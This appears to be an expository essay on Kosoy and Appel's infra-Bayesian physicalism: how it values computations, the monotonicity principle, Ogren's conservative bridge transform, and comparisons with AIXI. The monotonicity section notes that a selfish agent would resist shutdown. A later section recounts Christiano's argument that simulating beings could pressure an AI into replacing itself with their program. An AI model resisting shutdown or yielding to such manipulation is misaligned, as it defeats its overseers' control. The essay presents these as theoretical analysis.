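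A physicalist hypothesis can describe the game, which is an improvement on AIXI's hypotheses. Heat is part of the physical world, so it belongs in Φ, and the hypothesis can specify how hot the hardware gets when it runs G. If a policy launches a long search on a separate computer, the heat from that search also counts towards the policy's loss.

The heat from G's own deliberation is harder to handle. If G always overheats before it answers, taking one prize and opening the box have the same loss, because changing G's output does not change the computation G performs. This is correct for G, but comparing G's policies does not show that a program that produced less heat would have won ten prizes.

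Kosoy and Appel also define a score called physicalist intelligence for a program's source code, G. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as G's own policy, with the source code held fixed. Suppose a random policy is equally likely to take one prize or open the box, and each program has a hypothesis that describes its hardware correctly. A program that opens the box without overheating scores 1 bit, because only half of the random policies do as well. A program that overheats scores 0, because every policy does equally badly. A program that takes one prize after very little thought also scores 0, because opening the box would do better and produce no extra heat with the source code held fixed, although there may be no way to find that answer with so little computation. The score therefore doesn't distinguish this program, which wins a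 prize, from the one that overheats and wins nothing.

Kosoy and Appel expect that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist, because a program could read its own source code and search all policies for a nearly optimal one. Such a search would produce a lot of heat on real hardware, so the theory's most capable agents would have the most trouble with this game.

### Why losses attach to computations

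Defining the loss on physical states would require another bridge rule for each hypothesis, although it may seem more natural because people who want diamonds want physical objects. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so the designer would have to equip each one with a translation from its physical states into a fixed vocabulary of diamonds or paperclips. These translations would have the usual faults of bridge rules. Once a hypothesis includes a routine for finding paperclips, it takes little extra code to add that a constant of physics doubles whenever all the paperclips are red.

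Kosoy and Appel therefore define value in terms of computations, which are the same under every hypothesis. An agent that cares about a person's suffering cares about whether the world runs a program that amounts to that person suffering. It can care about this without observing it. Taping a photograph of a smiling face over its camera would not satisfy the agent's preference, because the photograph does not run the program of a happy person.

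The most detailed example is an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, and gliders are small patterns that move across it. The relevant programs calculate a cell's state from the states of nearby cells some steps earlier. A piece of the grid's history counts as real if it contains every earlier cell that could have influenced it and if, under every member of α, the programs produce the states it records. The agent's loss is the loss of the best such piece, assuming the rest of the grid turns out as badly as possible.

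The same method is meant to work for diamonds. The designer picks a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, such as classical chemistry, and treats its laws like the rule of the grid. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the world runs the computation that simulates it. If the agent's best model of the world is quantum mechanical, the bridge transform determines whether the quantum world runs the chemistry, so the agent does not have to search the model for atoms.

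This avoids the problem of ontology identification by changing what the agent values, so that a sufficiently exact simulation of diamond is worth as much to it as real diamond. Kosoy accepts this, and agreed when Filan suggested that such an agent could not distinguish a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one. This is a respectable philosophical position about happiness, but someone who asked for diamonds might be disappointed to get a computer simulation of them.

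A technical difficulty, raised by Soares, is that real matter might behave like atoms only most of the time. The physical world may then not determine the exact outputs of a chemistry program, and it is unclear how much diamond would count as real. Kosoy and Appel left open what to do when the theory that defines diamond has random laws.

### The monotonicity principle

For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, the relevant program is G. If L(d) is the loss of a complete life d, Kosoy and Appel set

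L(y, α) = min[h] max[d] L(d)

where h ranges over the histories that the agent experiences and d over the complete lives that continue h. If the world runs two copies through complete lives with losses of 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.2, and the worse-off copy makes no difference. If a copy dies early, the formula assumes the worst way its life could have continued. Suppose the luckier copy dies when its loss could still have ended up anywhere from 0.2 to 1. It then counts as 1, and the agent's loss rises to 0.9.

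Kosoy and Appel describe this formula as somewhat arbitrary. Other selfish losses are possible, but all must obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never raise the loss. The principle follows from the 2021 bridge transform, which can establish that a program runs but never that it does not. Whenever the transform allows a set α, it also allows every subset of α that contains y. Since the agent judges by the worst case, it must treat α as at least as bad as any of those subsets.

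Suppose a designer wants an agent to enjoy the red room and hate the green one. The middle column gives the losses the designer writes down. The last column gives the worst loss among the cases in which the world runs at least the programs listed. The agent acts on these losses.

| World runs G on | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red room only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
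| Green room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer no experience (0.5) to the green room alone (0.9). The agent is indifferent between them, because a world that seems to contain neither room might still be running G on the green room out of sight. It does prefer both rooms to the green room alone, as the designer intended, because the red room is an addition.

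A selfish agent therefore regards death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down, and it never regards an extra copy of itself as bad. An unselfish agent regards the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst possible outcome, and it never regards creating another world as harmful, however miserable the inhabitants. One critic imagined an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes that the same torture may already be happening in some unobserved part of the universe. Since further copies do not count, the torture adds nothing to the agent's loss, and it chooses to create and torture the person so that the child gets the ice cream.

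Kosoy and Appel also found the principle strange, and offered four responses in 2021. They thought the most plausible was that humans are not perfect physicalists, so a theory of human values would need to describe observers who treat their own viewpoint as special. Another was that the formalism might be wrong. A third was that an agent can never be sure death is the end, and the probability it gives to an afterlife may lead it to rank death above the worst outcome. The fourth was to accept the principle and revise our intuitions.

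The afterlife proposal seems to me a weak account of human preferences. People who would rather die than be tortured rarely prefer death because they think they might survive it.

 The preference is usually about the torture itself.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little damage in practice. An AI that adopted a user's losses in this form would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future worse than destruction, but by then something else would probably have gone terribly wrong already. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, because only the best would count. They saw little incentive for this unless the AI served several users. It might then give each user a separate world, and one user's world could contain things that another user would consider atrocities.

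### The conservative bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025), based on Kosoy's mathematics, removes the constraint. Ogren calls the 2021 operation the liberal bridge transform and replaces it with a conservative one. The new transform starts from the output of the old one and keeps only the contributions whose sets α are as large as possible, meaning that no weight could move to a larger set without breaking the rules. It then adds whatever else the definition of a valid belief requires, such as mixtures of these contributions. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to.

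For the screen that shows 0 whatever a program outputs, the liberal transform allows α to be either {0} or {0, 1}, so the program may or may not run. The conservative transform allows only {0, 1}, so the program does not run. With the conservative transform, an agent can act on a preference that a program not run, and the intended losses for the red and green rooms work unchanged. The agent can also have a reason to avoid simulating a suffering person in detail when a rougher estimate would do. Selfish agents no longer have to judge their situation by their best-off copy.

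A counterexample by Ogren shows the drawback of the conservative transform. It has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. A vague hypothesis allows both universes. Since the physical state is the same in both, the conservative transform gives α = {1, 2}, and no computation runs. A more precise hypothesis allows only universe 1. The largest possible α is now {1}, so the world counts as running the computation that distinguishes the two universes. The precise hypothesis therefore allows a possibility that the vague one excluded, even though it differs only in ruling out universe 2. This cannot happen under the liberal transform, because the vague hypothesis already allows α = {1}.

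Suppose the agent's loss is 1 if the computation runs and 0 if it does not. The worst expected loss is then 0 under the vague hypothesis and 1 under the precise one. Infra-Bayesian agents are normally guaranteed to do no worse than a hypothesis's worst case if the truth lies within that hypothesis. The guarantee fails here because the precise hypothesis lies within the vague one but has a higher worst-case loss. Kosoy and Appel anticipated this difficulty in 2021, when they considered keeping only the maximal points of the transform. They warned that this would break the transform's compatibility with more precise hypotheses and with more detailed descriptions of the world, and they expected it to harm learning in some way.

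Nobody has yet shown how serious the harm is. Kosoy thinks a trace of the monotonicity principle remains in the revised theory as a limit on learning, under which an agent can learn that a program is running but can never become confident that one is not.

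## How it compares with AIXI and how much of embedded agency it covers

Kosoy and Appel accepted strange constraints on an agent's preferences because they thought agents with a Cartesian boundary reason badly about the world. In 2021 they made four criticisms of such agents, using AIXI as their main example.

### The cost of a bridge rule

Solomonoff's weighting favors simple theories, as physicists do. But the laws of physics alone do not predict what AIXI's camera will record, so AIXI's hypothesis must also contain a bridge rule for reading its observations off the physical world, which Kosoy and Appel expect to be longer than the laws. A rule for reading observations off a clump of dust in outer space is about as long as one for a robot, so AIXI starts with no more reason to think it is the robot than the dust. A physicalist hypothesis only has to describe the physics, and the agent then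 looks for its own program.

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise an obvious objection. The bound on Solomonoff induction's losses implies that a bridge rule of 1,000 bits lowers the agent's log score by at most 1,000 points over its whole life, and a camera could supply 1,000 bits of evidence very quickly.

One reply is that extra bits can do far more harm when an agent has to act than when it only predicts. Suppose an agent must enter a password of n binary digits and gets a reward only if every digit is right. Each failure rules out only one password, so the time needed grows like 2^n. With 20 digits there are about a million passwords, and the agent needs about half a million tries on average. A predictor that repeatedly watched someone else enter the same password would lose only about 20 points while learning it.

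The game shows that description length can be a poor guide to learning time, but a bridge rule isn't much like a password. A wrong rule for reading the camera gives wrong predictions about nearly every frame, so the agent learns something from each mistake. A physicalist agent, too, would need half a million tries to guess an arbitrary password. Kosoy and Appel are more convincing about the late stages of learning, when only fairly accurate hypotheses remain. Evidence that distinguishes between them may arrive slowly, and a single rare mistake may be disastrous.

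### A towel over the camera

If someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, every pixel turns black. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. The exception is short because "all pixels black" is simple to describe in terms of observations. If it adds 10 bits, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing AIXI sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. Kosoy told Filan that a scientist would discard such a hypothesis immediately.

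A black camera is a complicated event to describe in terms of physics. A law with an exception for it would have to pick out the camera from all other matter in the universe, or pick out the computations in which the agent sees black. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would lengthen the hypothesis by about the length of the agent's source code. If that code is a million bits long, the hypothesis with the exception would have about 2^(−1,000,000) times the weight of ordinary physics. An agent with a very short program is much less protected against such hypotheses.

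### Origins and copies

The theory of evolution helps to explain why people exist, which is a reason to believe it. It also makes useful predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will lead to resistant bacteria. AIXI cannot treat its own existence as evidence for such a theory, because all its hypotheses provide it with observations. Kosoy told Filan that questions about what happened before the agent existed make no sense to a Cartesian agent, but this is too strong, since one of AIXI's programs could simulate billions of years of history before printing its first observation.

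A physicalist hypothesis can describe a universe that never runs the agent's program. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two theories. The agent is certain to exist under the first and has a 0.01 probability of existing under the second. A different policy is better under each theory, and choosing the better one lowers the loss by 0.4 if the agent exists. The first theory contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the comparison between policies, and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.002. The agent therefore bases its choice almost entirely on the theory under which it is certain to exist, although it never updates its prior.

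The physicalist agent does not count identical copies of itself, so a theory gains no influence over the agent's decisions by predicting more of them. A theory usually loses influence if it predicts that the universe runs the agent on every possible history. Every experience then happens whatever the agent does, so its choice of policy makes little difference to the loss. Kosoy and Appel mention contrived exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on the agent's actions.

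### Simulations by distant agents

The last charge builds on an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Suppose intelligent beings in another universe with simple laws of physics want to influence ours and work out that we are building a powerful AI. They simulate what the AI would see, then record the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons.

The AI then has two explanations for its observations. One combines our physics with a long bridge rule for the camera, and the other combines the beings' physics with a short rule for reading the spins. If the second is 100 bits shorter, it gets 2^100 times as much weight. The beings can make their simulation depart from our reality whenever they choose. They might make something terrible happen in the simulation unless the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed. By the time the real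 AI finds that the prediction was false, it has already replaced itself. This can happen even if the beings don't exist, as long as the AI considers their universe possible.

A physicalist agent finds that both universes run its program, and neither hypothesis needs a bridge rule. This removes the beings' main advantage, though their universe could still get more weight than ours if its laws were simpler. Kosoy and Appel hope that the agent could then protect itself by looking for agreement among its leading hypotheses. Looking for agreement would not help if a false hypothesis outweighed the true one by 2^100. Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would tend to agree with each other, because none of them privileges its own viewpoint. If so, an AI would not conclude that it was in a simulation when its users had no reason to think so.

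### Missing proofs about learning

These answers compare the lengths of hypotheses, so they remain informal until someone defines the simplicity prior that the 2021 theory left out. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could build this prior from programs that consult an oracle, whose unspecified answers would provide the Knightian uncertainty.

Kosoy and Appel also did not prove any regret bounds, which would limit how much worse the agent does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy expected a simple bound to hold if the agent could find out which universe it was in through an experiment that caused it no loss. The amount of computation the agent needs depends on the prior and is unknown in general. A bounded version of Solomonoff's prior would make the agent computable but would require an extreme amount of computation, while some much simpler priors might allow efficient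 algorithms.

Most of the progress since then has been on infra-Bayesian agents that keep the boundary between agent and environment. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option has a fixed set of distributions, unknown to the agent, and an adversary picks one from the set each round. Kosoy gave an algorithm for certain classes of these problems and proved a bound on its regret, measured against the best result the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems with many steps, and some of its hypotheses predict the results of only one recommended action in each state. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation is needed for problems like those in Kosoy's thesis. None of this work requires an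 agent to find itself in a physical world, and in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory.

Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. It does not require them to learn about the physical universe in general, because some actions, called traps, have irreversible consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the smallest possible loss forever, and any other move leads to the largest. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what the agent should do.

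Kosoy's agent learns about computations instead. During training it runs programs on a simulator, for example to test plans in a rough model of the world, and then writes a program to control its actions. To show that the agent learns, a theorem would have to prove that its average regret approaches zero as computing time grows. This definition of learning ignores the side effects of the simulator's own computations, such as heat or the suffering of a simulated person, because accounting for them would usually rule out the unlimited experiments that learning needs.

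### Could AIXI learn physicalism?

Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable prior. For a selfish agent, the physicalist theory amounts to an unusual prior over actions and observations, so AIXI might seem able to learn physicalism from experience.

A description of the physicalist prior has to include the agent's source code, because the prior depends on where that code runs. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code to include. A computable agent does have finite source code, but Kosoy and Appel cite a result that its intelligence, as measured with Solomonoff's prior, is limited by its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it). A highly intelligent Cartesian agent must therefore have a long program, so it gives physicalism a tiny weight and would need a great deal of data to overcome that low weight.

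The same penalty applies in the other direction. Expressing a Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist terms requires connecting the agent's source code to its actions, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to the hypothesis that the boundary is real. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a prior could measure complexity relative to the agent's source code, which would make the two approaches roughly equivalent for selfish agents. But such a prior would also seem to make laws about what the agent sees simple again, which would bring back the problem of the towel.

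Kosoy later told Filan about a way around the penalty. If a Cartesian agent can run programs on a separate computer, it may be able to refer to itself through a short program on that computer. AIXI could do this if the computer had a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops. Some Cartesian agents might therefore discover physicalism by themselves, but Kosoy thinks the theory would still be needed to work out what they would end up believing.

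### When the boundary is real

If an agent is separate from its environment, a physicalist description should give the same answers as a Cartesian one. Kosoy and Appel proved that it does for ordinary causal environments, which depend on the agent only through the actions it actually takes. They let each physical state be a complete record of actions and observations, and left the agent's policy unspecified. Under the bridge transform, the world then runs G on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian description. The result still holds if the agent has a computer, provided the computer reports correctly and the other programs it runs do not depend on the agent's policy.

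The Cartesian and physicalist losses can differ when someone simulates the agent. Suppose an agent raises one hand in a green room and its life then ends, with a loss of 0.5. To predict what it would have done in a red room, Omega simulates it there, with a loss of 0.1. The Cartesian loss is 0.5, because the red room was only hypothetical. The selfish physicalist agent counts the simulation as a real experience, and under the 2021 formula only its best-off copy matters, so its loss is 0.1. Kosoy and Appel thought that unselfish agents could avoid this difference but did not work out how.

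Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no "physicalist AIXI" that is optimal by definition. Such an agent would need an infinite score on Kosoy and Appel's scale of physicalist intelligence, but the scale only applies to agents with source code, and an uncomputable agent has none. Kosoy and Appel considered giving the agent an unlimited table of hard-coded answers instead. This is circular, because the best policy depends on the agent's code, and writing that policy into the code changes the code. They saw no obvious way to show that any agent of this kind follows the best policy for its own code.

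### Repairs that stay close to AIXI

Reflective AIXI, developed at MIRI, expands AIXI's set of hypotheses to include machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The oracle gives consistent answers when several agents' predictions depend on each other, so an agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, though it can never confirm that its current answer is final. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), they and two colleagues used the same technique to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

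Joint AIXI, which predicts actions and observations as one sequence, is simpler but harder to prove anything about. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a sequence of actions can stop it from learning the echoing world. Any such sequence must be uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

The original forecast probabilities may add up to less than one because some programs stop printing, so the positive theorem rescales them. The theorem covers every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random environments.

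Joint AIXI also learns about the world from its own actions, because each action adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. Meulemans and colleagues develop this idea further with a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by betraying the other if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Their agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, and so cooperates. The same reasoning extends to agents that are similar but not identical, because a universe whose agents share much of their code has a shorter description and therefore more weight. A physicalist agent can cooperate with an exact twin for a different reason. Both run the same program on the same input, so one policy determines both actions. To cooperate with a program that is only similar, it would need a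 hypothesis that connected the two programs' outputs.

Reflective AIXI, joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues keep a record in which some entries are actions and others are observations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is only a group of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

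Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the labels for actions and observations from the world, but the agent's program still receives a history of labelled actions and observations from fixed sets. The guarantees that Kosoy and Appel hope to prove also exclude an agent whose memory has been damaged, because under the fair definition, it is responsible only for histories that really happened.

### The four subproblems

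*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says the theory handles embedded agency "by default" because the agent's body is just another part of the universe. This is reasonable for embedded world-models, one of the four subproblems Demski and Garrabrant identify, but it overstates how well the theory handles the other three.

Even for world-models, infra-Bayesianism had already addressed part of the problem before physicalism. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian is supposed to know every consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the output of a program open until it has run the program. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to this treatment of logical uncertainty, but uses it to determine what the physical world computes. Physicalism does add a description of the world without a privileged observer, and a way for the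 agent to locate itself in that world.

These two uses of uncertainty are in some tension. A good reasoner should be able to make an educated guess about the output of a program it hasn't run, such as a 90% probability that it is 0. But the bridge transform works properly only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output.

In decision theory, an infra-Bayesian agent with Knightian uncertainty about its own choice avoids the division by zero in the problem of choosing between a five- and a ten-dollar bill, because it can still calculate the loss from taking the five. Kosoy credits infra-Bayesianism with this kind of counterfactual too. Physicalism adds the rule for which copies of the agent a policy controls. Kosoy also thinks physicalism matters for bargains between agents in different universes, since each agent must decide how much weight to give the other's universe.

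Infra-Bayesianism also helps with robust delegation, because the agent can reason about a smarter successor without having to simulate it in full. Kosoy told Filan that a first investigation of self-improvement would not need physicalism. Physicalism does make it easier to say what it means for two agents to want the same thing. Losses are assigned to computations, so a person and a robot with entirely different senses can have the same loss function. But this doesn't explain how the robot would learn the person's losses, or how either could check that a successor shared them. The theory may even make self-improvement unattractive to a selfish agent, because such an agent cares only about runs of its own program, and replacing itself with a better one would seem to count as death.

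The theory covers subsystem alignment least. It ranks policies, whereas subsystem alignment concerns what might go wrong inside a program that searches for a good policy. Its treatment of simulation hypotheses comes closest, since a hostile agent inside a hypothesis can influence the decisions of the agent considering it. In the notes on learning, Kosoy also argues informally that a hostile process is unlikely to learn how to attack the outside world during training, when the learner receives no observations from that world.
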